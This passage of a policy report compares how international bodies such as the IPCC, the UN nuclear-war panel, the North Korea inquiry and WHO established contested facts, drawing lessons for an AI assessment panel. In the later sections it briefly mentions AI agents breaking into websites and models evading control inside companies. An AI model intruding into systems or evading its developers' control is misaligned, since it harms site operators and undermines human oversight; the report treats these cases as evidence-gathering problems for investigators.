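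The conferences also presented this material to about 150 governments, most of which had never studied nuclear war themselves. A health ministry official could hear about burns, food supply and false alarms in the same two days, which was useful even where the findings had already been published.

### From the findings to a ban

Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, the Mexican vice minister who chaired the Nayarit conference, ended his summary by calling for a "legally binding instrument" and declared the conference "a point of no return". The summary was his own, and no government had to approve it. According to Williams, the call for a treaty surprised even Kmentt, whose government was to host the next conference. Australia and several NATO members objected.

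Austria took more care to keep its own view separate from the summary. The Vienna summary records that most delegations wanted a legal framework for eliminating nuclear weapons and others preferred gradual steps. Austria put its own commitment, to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", in a separate pledge, which it said bound no other state. More than 100 states later joined the pledge.

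By then two groups of states were drawing different conclusions from much the same facts. At the NPT's 2015 review conference, Austria spoke for 159 states that wanted nuclear weapons never to be used again "under any circumstances". Two days later, Australia spoke for 26 states, most of them allies that rely on US nuclear weapons for protection. They welcomed Austria's statement and agreed that the consequences of nuclear use would be horrific, but argued that disarmament required the cooperation of nuclear-armed states. Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan joined both statements. For those few weeks, governments with opposed policies could cite something close to a shared factual record, which the conferences had produced.

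Supporters of a ban then moved to the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers have no veto. In 2017, 122 states adopted the TPNW, which prohibits its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in January 2021 and had 75 parties when its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI.

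### Whether the organisers chose facts to fit a conclusion

Critics of the conferences accept most of the findings about nuclear explosions. They object that the organisers examined the harm nuclear weapons could do but not their possible benefit in deterring war. Germany told the Nayarit conference that nuclear weapons had "greatly contributed to preventing armed conflict" between NATO and the Soviet bloc. If so, eliminating them could make a large conventional war more likely, and an assessment of humanitarian consequences that omits such a war is incomplete.

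Williams adds that the organisers did not want the nuclear powers to influence the outcome. ICAN, the international campaign for a ban, was Norway's official civil society partner and received most of its money from the Norwegian government between 2010 and 2013. One American official recalled that, when asked what more Washington could do, a leader of the ban movement replied, "I'm not interested in the U.S. doing more." Williams thinks the conferences could have remained a "big tent" for educating governments and the public, but the call for a ban shut the nuclear powers out. She had explored the "big tent" idea in 2015 in Chatham House's *The Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*.

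Kmentt replied that the nuclear powers never addressed the evidence. They acknowledged the consequences in general terms and then criticised a possible ban, which he called deflection. He also rejected the charge that the conferences ignored security, since states without nuclear weapons have security interests too, including avoiding starvation caused by another country's war. If deterrence can fail, Kmentt argued, its supporters have to weigh what they believe it prevents against the consequences of failure. A government that waits for a safer world before it disarms may wait for ever, because it will always be able to cite some threat.

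That is a good answer to the claim that humanitarian evidence is irrelevant to security, but it does not fill the gap in the record. Kmentt described the findings on consequences and risks as "empirically demonstrable facts". That description fits burns and fallout much better than the likelihood of nuclear war. The benefits of deterrence are harder still to observe, because there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare with the real one. The conferences could have set out that uncertainty, but the Vienna summary lists total elimination as "the only assurance" against a nuclear explosion among its conclusions from the expert sessions. That statement is strictly true, but it is also a policy recommendation.

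There is evidence that the factual approach was partly a tactic. According to Williams, Kmentt has acknowledged that a discussion of facts was attractive because it would be "more difficult to criticize" and could isolate the nuclear powers. This motive does not make the findings about burns or fallout false, but it helps explain why American officials distrusted the meetings, which some organisers had described to them as educational and others as a route to a ban.

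### The UN panel on nuclear war

The next attempt looks much more like a scientific assessment, although it began among the ban treaty's members. They had appointed a Scientific Advisory Group, and the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that it reported to them in 2023. That December the group recommended a new global study of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the study to the General Assembly, where states outside the treaty could vote on it and put forward experts.

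On 1 November 2024, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the study by 144 votes to 3. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, China voted in favour and the United States abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). Eight NATO members supported the study, UNA-UK reported, although France and the United Kingdom had reportedly urged the alliance to vote no. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

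Laura Grego, a scientist quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024), saw "no good rationale" for refusing an independent study. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group, took the opposition as proof that some nuclear powers want to hide the effects from the public. The votes do not prove that, because the Union of Concerned Scientists article predicted that the study would "help build momentum for the elimination of nuclear weapons", and a government that wants to keep its weapons could oppose the study for that reason.

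The Secretary-General announced the panel's 21 members in July 2025. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, they include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos and Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Another member, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton sits on the ban treaty's advisory group, and Georgiy Stenchikov has worked on models of nuclear cooling since the 1980s. All serve in a personal capacity, as members of the UN's AI panel do. The vice-chair, Andrew Haines, teaches in London, although Britain voted against the study.

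This membership makes it harder to dismiss the panel as a campaign. Its task is also narrower than the conferences' task. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, Cetto (2025), who chairs the panel, told governments that it would determine where scientists agree and where they need more research. One working group covers blast, fire, radiation and climate, another the direct effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and a third the knock-on effects on economies and government. Unlike the UN's AI panel, it may commission new studies as well as review existing ones. Its report is due at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

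The panel's mandate covers the effects of nuclear war but not its likelihood, so the panel will not settle the argument about deterrence. It could, however, tell governments how seriously to take the famine models, which the conferences had no way to do.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has much more elaborate procedures for handling disagreement. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN's environment programme set it up in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Like the UN's AI panel, it does no research of its own. It publishes a large assessment every five to seven years, with one volume on the physical science of climate change, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions.

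Governments and accredited observer organisations, such as universities and scientific societies, nominate the authors. Elected scientists on the panel's bureau choose from the nominees based on expertise and a balance of regions, sexes and experience. The unpaid authors write a first draft for other experts to review and a second for experts and governments to review, and they must respond to every comment. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments.

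Governments then meet for a week or more to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates propose changes to each sentence, and the chair moves on when nobody objects. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without rewriting them.

Approval by consensus makes it awkward for a government to disown a summary later, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income because some countries feared the effect on climate negotiations. The figures remained in the longer report, where far fewer people would see them. Approval also does not always commit a government to the findings. In 2018, the first Trump administration joined in approving a summary on 1.5°C of warming, then said that acceptance did not mean endorsement.

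### What the American withdrawal has changed

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, in a memorandum covering 66 international organisations. In practice, this means the government stops sending delegates and money. American officials had already missed the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025. Any UN member state can join, so a later administration could return by sending a delegation.

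The order came too late to affect the choice of authors for the next assessment. In 2025, when the US government was no longer organising nominations, American universities with observer status and the American Geophysical Union formed an alliance to put forward candidates. That August the IPCC named 664 authors from 111 countries, including dozens at American institutions. University researchers can still take part, but they have to find travel money that the government used to provide. Federal scientists are in a much weaker position. Katherine Calvin, co-chair of the group on cutting emissions and then NASA's chief scientist, did not travel to Hangzhou, and NASA cancelled the contract for the group's American support staff.

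The United States has historically contributed the most money to the IPCC, but other governments can cover the loss. The IPCC's central budget is only several million Swiss francs a year, because its authors are unpaid.

Leaving the IPCC also does not close off any American data, since the panel relies on published research. Cuts to science inside the United States threaten the evidence more than withdrawal does. In May 2025, the US weather and ocean agency stopped updating its database of disasters that cost more than a billion dollars. A non-profit group, Climate Central, revived it that autumn and hired the scientist who had run it. Non-profits could not easily replace satellites or ocean sensors in the same way.

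The clearest loss is American approval of the summaries. The next assessment may be just as sound without it, but, as with the International AI Safety Report, other governments will not be able to cite an American endorsement. The United States also gives up the chance to resist changes sought by other governments. Saudi Arabia has often pressed for weaker language on fossil fuels, and it will face one fewer large delegation. The first big test should come in 2027, when governments are due to approve a special report on cities.

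### Where AI differs

Outsiders could study nuclear weapons without help from the states that owned them because the relevant physics was public. To estimate how a city would burn, a researcher needs to know the size of the explosion and the amount of fuel in the buildings, not the design of the warhead. Climate researchers can likewise draw on measurements and models from many countries. Researchers cannot similarly work out what a frontier model can do from published facts about it. Someone has to test the model, and its developer usually controls access.

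The closest nuclear parallel is the history of accidents and near-misses, where the evidence was in government files. Historians know much more about American incidents than about Russian or Chinese ones, mainly because American authorities released more documents, often decades later. Researchers assessing how often AI models had evaded control inside a company would face the same uneven record, but they could not wait 30 years for the files.

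AI also changes too fast for these procedures. The UN's 1988 study of nuclear war was its most recent for more than three decades, and much of it stayed useful because warheads still work the same way. Developers release new frontier AI models every few months, so a report that took two years, as the one on nuclear war did, or seven, as the IPCC has taken at its slowest, would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

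Companies are also harder to replace than governments. When the US government withdrew from climate science, American universities could nominate authors because they already employed people who did the research. No university trains frontier models, and the engineers who train them usually owe their employers confidentiality. A Los Alamos scientist can bring the UN panel knowledge that has been in the open literature for years, whereas an AI company employee who joins an international panel may be unable to tell it which of its findings they know to be out of date.

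## How have investigators established facts about states that refused access?

A UN commission documented prison camps in North Korea without entering the country, and scientists traced a banned gas to eastern China using measurements taken in South Korea and Japan. Other investigators had less success. A World Health Organization advisory group could not settle how COVID-19 began. After Russia ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea, eleven governments built a replacement, which North Korea dismisses. All of these investigators wanted to know what had happened in a particular place, which is harder to learn from outside than the physics of a nuclear explosion.

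### Prison camps in North Korea

The UN Human Rights Council set up its commission of inquiry on North Korea in March 2013. North Korea said it would "totally reject and disregard" the decision, and it rebuffed or ignored every request for a visit. China refused to let the commission into its region bordering North Korea. The three unpaid commissioners, led by the retired Australian judge Michael Kirby, had a staff of nine and less than a year to do the work.

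The UN commission of inquiry on North Korea turned to people who had left the country. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and the commission interviewed over 240 more people in confidence. It invited North Korea to attend the hearings and ask questions. The state news agency instead accused the witnesses of making up their stories. The commission asked North Korea for proof, received none, and gave the witnesses a chance to respond to the accusation. It also posted recordings of the hearings online so that anyone could judge the testimony.

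The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014) sets out the commission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", which required a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe something had happened. This is less than a prosecutor would need for an indictment. For an individual case, the commission generally required one credible first-hand source and a second credible source that independently supported it. It judged a witness's honesty separately from the accuracy of the account, because an honest person can misremember.

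In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, one of the best-known witnesses in the inquiry into North Korea, admitted that parts of his life story were wrong, including where and when some events happened. North Korea used the admission to attack the whole inquiry. But the findings on the camps also drew on testimony from other former prisoners, guards and people who had lived nearby.

Satellite images gave investigators evidence that did not depend on witnesses' memories. North Korea denied having political prison camps, but commercial images confirmed four of them. A UN commission of inquiry estimated that these camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. It asked states with better satellites for sharper images but did not get them. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) concluded that North Korea was committing crimes against humanity, including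 extermination, enslavement and torture, under policies set at the highest level of the state.

The commission acknowledged gaps in its evidence. At most 30,000 North Koreans had left the country and could have testified. Most of them came from provinces near China, so the record covers the north better than the rest of the country. Many would not testify because they feared for their relatives. Most of those who did testify disliked the government, so the commission also read what North Korea had told other UN bodies. Because people often took years to reach safety, the commission could not confirm many of the latest abuses that campaigners and journalists had reported, and its record is better on long-standing practices than on recent events.

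North Korea could not stop the inquiry, but it has since reinforced its border with China. Far fewer people now get out, which makes another inquiry harder. For *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) still interviewed 314 people who had left between 2014 and 2025, and satellite images showed at least four camps still in operation. No international court has taken up the case.

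### A banned gas over eastern China

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to end production by 2010, and they reported almost none from 2006 onward. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, but less of it remains each year, so scientists could predict how quickly the amount in the atmosphere should fall.

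Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that it was falling too slowly. At remote measuring sites, the concentration had dropped by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it dropped by only 1.0. The atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a roughly known rate, about one part in 57.5 of the total each year, so the researchers could calculate emissions from a simple balance:

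annual emissions = amount destroyed in the year − fall in the total amount

If the total falls more slowly while the rate of destruction stays the same, someone must be emitting more. By this calculation, emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 in 2002–2012 to about 67,000 in 2014–2016.

A change in air circulation could have produced a similar slowdown, so Montzka and colleagues looked for evidence to distinguish the two explanations. Most industry is in the northern hemisphere and its pollution takes time to spread south, so new emissions should widen the difference between the hemispheres. The difference had grown by half, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 had since 2012 also been rich in other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. However, the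 simulations also suggested that circulation might account for up to half of the calculated rise in emissions.

Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause, because the rate of leakage would have had to double in 15 years. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

A team that included Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol then narrowed down the location. They used readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to China to detect plumes of pollution before they disperse. The researchers explained in Dialogue Earth that they fed weather data into computer models to simulate how the plumes travel, then worked out which sources would produce those readings. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise, with most of the increase coming from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces.

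Eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The source of the rest remained unknown because the readings came from two stations in eastern Asia, which can detect little of what is emitted in other parts of the world. The readings also could not show which industry was responsible or how much new CFC-11 was still trapped in foam.

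The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already gone to China after the 2018 study and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam manufacturers, many of them in the same area. The two kinds of evidence were stronger together, because the air samples could not identify a factory and a government could have dismissed the factories the campaigners found as a few isolated offenders.

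Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) then used measurements from the same stations to estimate that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than the roughly 7,200 before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement reduced emissions, though the air samples cannot prove why the factories stopped.

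### The origins of COVID-19

WHO's advisory group on new pathogens, SAGO, had 27 members from different countries and disciplines. Between November 2021 and June 2025 it reviewed scientific papers, presentations by researchers, and whatever intelligence statements it could obtain, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS‑CoV‑2*. SAGO could ask governments for data but not compel them to answer.

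WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that China had not provided hundreds of viral genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan markets, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, all of which WHO had repeatedly requested (CIDRAP, *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*). The sequences could help show how the virus first spread among people. The market records might lead to the farms that supplied infected animals, and the laboratory records bear directly on whether there was an accident.

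In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can be certain when, where or how the virus entered the human population. The group could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, called that hypothesis "speculative and unsupported by scientific evidence" in the Saudi Gazette. Her description is accurate, but much of the evidence of any accident would be in the records that China withheld, so the lack of published support is only weak evidence against one.

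Other governments withheld evidence too. Health Policy Watch reported that the group had asked China, Germany and the United States about an unpublished intelligence report described in the press, and had received nothing by the time of writing. The group did see some intelligence material, which Venter found very speculative. When governments publicly suspect a laboratory accident but keep their reasons secret, an international body cannot test the suspicion.

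Even a partial release of data could help. In 2023 China's disease control agency released genetic data from samples collected at a Wuhan market early in the pandemic. According to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the data added to the evidence that animals susceptible to the virus had been at the market. The data did not show that any of those animals had been infected and passed the virus on.

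The report satisfied few people. One member resigned before publication and three others had their names removed from it, Global News reported. China's National Health Commission complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals" and said that the group had found no new evidence, according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). A critic quoted by IPS (2025) similarly said that the report added almost nothing to the work of a few independent investigators. However, the group did establish publicly which data are missing and which conclusions depend on them, so a later investigator would know what to ask for.

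### Sanctions monitoring after the Russian veto

From 2009, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on how North Korea evaded sanctions. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so governments could cite its findings as more than a Western view. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

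Russia argued that the panel had become a tool of Western governments and that the sanctions should have an expiry date. It also had a direct interest in the panel's work, because the panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying munitions for Russia's war in Ukraine. The Council had designed the panel to monitor North Korea, but the panel's inquiries had come to involve Russia, which, unlike North Korea, has a veto on the Council.

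In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. It combines information from its member governments with public sources. Its 2025 report on North Korea's hackers also drew on private companies, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). The team found that the hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). Of this, $1.4 billion came from one cryptocurrency exchange, Bybit. Such thefts are comparatively easy to study from outside North Korea because the victims are abroad and public ledgers record most cryptocurrency payments.

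The team has had more difficulty counting people. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad illegally, nearly all of them in China and Russia. The upper figure is almost three times the lower one, so the estimate is less precise than a number like 101,280 implies. A year earlier, OHCHR had written that no credible figures existed for how many remained abroad. The team may have had better information by then, but readers cannot check, because some of its evidence comes from governments that do not publish their sources.

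Before publication, the team notified 35 countries that North Korean workers were on their territory, and it printed the replies that contained substantial new information. This gives the countries it names a fair hearing, but it does not make up for the team consisting of the United States and its allies and close partners. *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reported that North Korea called the team a "ghost group" and accused it of fabricating the report. The team's own members seem to regard it as second best, since MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* urged the Security Council to bring back the old panel.

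### Effects outside the country or company

Investigators can use an effect that crosses a border only if they can trace it to its source. Scientists could do this for CFC-11 emissions by following the wind back to where the gas was released. COVID-19 killed millions of people outside China, but either an infected animal or an infected laboratory worker could have started much the same pandemic, and most of the evidence that might distinguish between these origins is in Wuhan.

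AI incidents often resemble the pandemic in this respect. When OpenAI's agents broke into websites in 2026, the sites' operators could examine their own servers without asking OpenAI. Server records can show what an intruder did and which internet addresses it used, but they would rarely show what instructions the agents had, whether a safeguard failed, or how often similar attempts had gone unnoticed. A biological attack would be even harder to trace to a model, because the pathogen would carry no sign that its maker had consulted one.

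The CFC-11 researchers could also compare their measurements with a prediction. Governments had reported almost no production, which implied that CFC-11 in the atmosphere would decline at a certain rate, and the measured rate did not match. Outsiders can check an AI company's public statements in a similar way. If a developer reports that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, but testers using the released model get help a third of the time, the gap is evidence even if the company explains nothing. But AI has no long series of measurements like the one for CFC-11, so a gradual change in how often models cause harm could easily go unnoticed.

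This kind of check also works only for released models. Outsiders cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally, just as atmospheric scientists cannot detect a gas before it leaves the factory.

### Witnesses who have left

Employees can leave an AI company much more easily than citizens can leave North Korea. AI employees often move to competitors, and many live in countries with a free press. An inquiry modelled on Kirby's could hold hearings in San Francisco or London and invite the companies to question the witnesses.

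But the two-source rule would be difficult to apply to AI companies. Thousands of people had passed through North Korea's prisons, and the camps had operated in much the same way for decades, so testimony from different years could support the same finding. By contrast, perhaps a dozen engineers know how a company handled one alarming test result. If two of them describe it, their employer can probably guess who they are, even if the inquiry withholds their names. Confidentiality agreements may also keep employees silent, although the law protects some whistleblowers.

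Former AI employees' information also goes out of date sooner than refugees' testimony. A refugee who needed three years to reach Seoul could describe a camp that was still holding prisoners, but an engineer who left an AI company three years ago has never worked on its current models. Former employees could say a good deal about how a company operates, such as whether managers overruled safety staff, but much less about what its latest model can do.

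Kirby's commission also had to allow for its witnesses' likely bias, since people who flee a government usually dislike it. The same problem arises with former employees, some of whom leave because they disagree with how a company handles risk, while more contented colleagues stay and say nothing. Their testimony is still worth considering, but investigators have reason to look for documents that support it.

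### Physical traces

Satellites can photograph a data centre as easily as a prison camp. Researchers can estimate how much computing a data centre could do from its size, cooling equipment and power supply, but they cannot see what it is computing. A picture of a data centre mostly confirms what its owner has already announced, whereas an image of a North Korean camp confirmed what the government denied.

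An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is the closest thing AI has to an air sample. Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the evidence, and researchers in any country can repeat one another's tests. This works only for developers that publish their weights, and the leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private.

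Some evidence also disappears before investigators can collect it. Wuhan's authorities closed and cleaned the Huanan seafood market at the start of 2020, and even full cooperation today could not produce samples from animals that nobody tested at the time. AI companies may likewise delete their logs after weeks or months to save money or protect privacy. An investigator who arrives a year after an incident may find a company that is willing to help but no longer has the records.

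Governments may hold evidence of their own but refuse to share it. Kirby's commission asked for better satellite images and WHO asked for intelligence reports, and governments withheld both. If a company refused to give evidence to an international inquiry into AI, the inquiry could ask the American and British governments, which test models themselves, but past experience suggests that it should not count on getting much.

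### A mandate that the investigated party cannot block

North Korea could not veto Kirby's commission because the Human Rights Council decides by majority. In this case, the council did not need a vote. The atmospheric scientists needed no mandate to measure air in South Korea and Japan. The sanctions panel had the strongest formal mandate, from the Security Council, but it was the only one of the three that a single state shut down.

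The United States and China host almost all the leading AI developers, and both have a veto in the Security Council, so an inquiry that depended on the Council would exist only as long as neither objected. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, which appointed the UN's AI panel in February 2026 despite a US vote against it.

An investigation with a secure mandate can still fail to obtain evidence. China could not veto WHO's advisory group, but it could leave the group's requests unanswered. The AI panel is in a similar position, and its limited task leaves little room for the hearings and confidential interviews that gave Kirby's commission most of its evidence.

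## How have international bodies dealt with industries that withheld evidence?

American lawsuits forced cigarette makers to release internal files, which WHO searched for signs that the companies had interfered in its work. WHO's cancer agency and European regulators disagreed about a weedkiller after reviewing partly different sets of studies. Investigators in Lebanon counted unexploded bomblets and found about ten times as many as the weapon's test results implied.

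### The tobacco files

By the 1990s doctors had known for decades that smoking causes cancer. It was also well known that cigarette makers opposed efforts to reduce smoking, but outsiders knew much less about their methods. Lawsuits in the United States, including one that Minnesota settled in 1998, then forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1999 WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, learned from an internal report that some of these pages described attempts to obstruct the organisation. She appointed four outside experts to investigate.

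For WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), eight researchers spent six months searching online databases and two document stores, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. They identified more than 700 relevant documents and interviewed about a dozen people, mainly to clarify what the documents meant.

The investigators found that Philip Morris executives had met in Boca Raton, Florida, in 1988 and drawn up a plan against 26 threats to the industry, with WHO's tobacco programme at the top. A document from British American Tobacco (BAT) described an association of tobacco growers as a "front" for lobbying in developing countries. In the early 1990s an industry research body paid Gaston Vettorazzi, a retired WHO official, more than $150,000. During that time he reviewed pesticides for WHO, including some used on tobacco, without telling WHO officials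 who was paying him. Cigarette makers also spent millions of dollars trying to influence a study of passive smoking by WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). When the results came out in 1998, the companies persuaded journalists around the world that the study had found no increased risk.

Documents that executives wrote for one another are good evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved, because a consultant has reason to exaggerate his success to his client. For example, a BAT official wrote that Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, had persuaded WHO's regional office for the Americas to drop tobacco from its priorities. An official at that office denied this, and Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him. The experts acknowledged that they had taken the documents largely at face value and that few dated from after 1995.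 BAT, which ran the Guildford document store, took about 11 weeks to supply copies and withheld two of the documents the experts asked for. The experts thought it "reasonable to believe" that the interference had caused significant harm, but they could not measure that harm.

WHO had no power to demand these files. It got them because American courts had obtained them, and by then much of the conduct they described was a decade old. An international AI panel could similarly use documents that come out in lawsuits against AI companies. The panel could afford eight researchers, but it could not choose when the documents appeared or which subjects they covered.

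### Why the tobacco treaty keeps the industry out

In 2001 WHO's member states cited the experts' findings in a resolution on tobacco industry interference. Two years later they adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In November 2008 the treaty's members adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*.

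The guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Governments should keep tobacco employees off any committee that sets or advises on policy, and off delegations to the treaty's meetings. Officials should meet the companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public if possible. Governments should also require the companies to report on production, marketing, lobbying and political donations, and punish them for false information. Cigarette makers therefore have to supply evidence but have no part in judging it. Governments are encouraged but not obliged to follow the guidelines, and Fooks, Smith and colleagues noted that countries differ considerably in how fully they have implemented the treaty.

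Separating the supply of evidence from the judging of it would work well for AI. The case for excluding the industry entirely is weaker than it was for tobacco. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas AI models have many valuable uses and no developer would profit from a catastrophe. There is also no evidence that AI companies have secretly campaigned against the UN panel as tobacco companies did against WHO. But a developer gains from a finding that its own model is safe or that a competitor's is not, which is enough reason to keep its employees from judging either.

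Excluding industry would also hurt an AI panel more than it hurt WHO. University doctors could study smokers without help from cigarette makers, but no university has trained a frontier model. Someone who works on such models every day may know that a widely cited safety test stopped being informative months ago, or that a published result depends on a setting left out of the paper. If the UN panel dropped its members from Google DeepMind and Meta, it would have few other people to ask.

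IARC can keep such knowledge without giving up independence by bringing in an expert who has a conflict of interest as an "invited specialist". The specialist answers questions and joins discussions but does not help decide whether a substance causes cancer. An AI panel could likewise ask an engineer from Google DeepMind how developers test for biological risks, then have its other members write the findings on models from Google and its competitors.

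### One weedkiller, two classifications

IARC reviews only studies that are publicly available. In March 2015, 17 scientists convened by IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, said it was outraged. That November, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency also considers it unlikely to cause cancer. Both agencies had used unpublished company studies as well as public ones.

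People often attribute the disagreement to the difference between hazard and risk. A substance is a hazard if it can cause harm in some circumstances, while the risk is how likely harm is at the amounts people encounter. IARC judges only hazard. In 2016 an expert panel of WHO and the UN's food agency could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but thought it unlikely to give people cancer through their food. That conclusion is compatible with IARC's. The EPA concentrated on what the public eats, whereas IARC also considered people who spray the chemical for a living, according to FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*.

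This explanation does not apply to EFSA, which also judged the hazard but reached the opposite conclusion. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, defended the European decision. All of them worked for EFSA or for the German institute that prepared its assessment. They pointed out that both sides relied mostly on company experiments, because only one usable published study had tested pure glyphosate for cancer in animals. IARC could use six company studies, two in mice and four in rats, because regulators had published summaries of them. The European assessors read the original reports and had five more studies that IARC did not use.

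In both of the additional mouse studies, at least one type of tumour became more common as the dose of glyphosate rose. The European assessors discounted one study because the increase appeared only at more than 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. That is over four times the recommended maximum for such experiments, and the mice were unwell in other ways at that level. The assessors discounted the other study because studies at similar doses did not show the same pattern.

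How the two groups weighed the evidence probably mattered more than which studies they had. In a 1993 experiment that both considered, researchers gave three groups of 50 male mice different doses of glyphosate and a fourth group none. Four mice on the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and no mice in the other groups did. IARC's scientists looked for a trend across all 200 mice. If glyphosate had no effect, the chance that all four cancers would occur in the highest-dose group is

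C(50,4) / C(200,4) ≈ 0.4%

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four mice from n. The European assessors gave more weight to comparing the highest-dose group with the 50 untreated mice. The chance then is

C(50,4) / C(100,4) ≈ 6%

which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They added that four cancers in 50 was within the range the laboratory had seen in untreated mice in other experiments. Members of IARC's group replied that an experiment's own untreated mice should count for more than mice from earlier ones. The trend test does use more of the data. But anyone who checks many types of tumour in a dozen studies will find some trends by chance, which is why the European assessors looked for the same result in several studies.

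The two groups also weighed the same human studies differently. Several compared people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, to people without it, and some of these found more glyphosate use among the patients. A study that followed American pesticide users over time found no clear link. IARC called these results "limited evidence" that glyphosate causes cancer in humans. Most of the European experts called the evidence "very limited" and gave more weight to the study that followed people over time.

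Access to company data seems to have mattered more when IARC and the EPA disagreed over whether glyphosate damages DNA. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) found that the two agencies had relied on largely different sets of tests. IARC used published studies, many of them on the weedkillers people spray, which contain other chemicals besides glyphosate. The EPA also counted unpublished company studies and concentrated on pure glyphosate. Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing over Roundup, but anyone can check his finding against the two agencies' lists of studies.

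### Whether to admit unpublished company data

Critics of IARC say judging hazard alone gives the public little useful information. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, complained that the agency considers any evidence that something might cause cancer, however irrelevant to the doses people receive. The rule against unpublished studies can also exclude good evidence that does not come from a company. Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's glyphosate group, had known of unpublished US government research that showed no link with cancer. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that defends biotechnology, reported that Blair had said the data would have made the classification less likely. IARC's supporters had conflicts of interest as well. Christopher Portier, an invited specialist to the group, later advised a law firm involved in glyphosate lawsuits.

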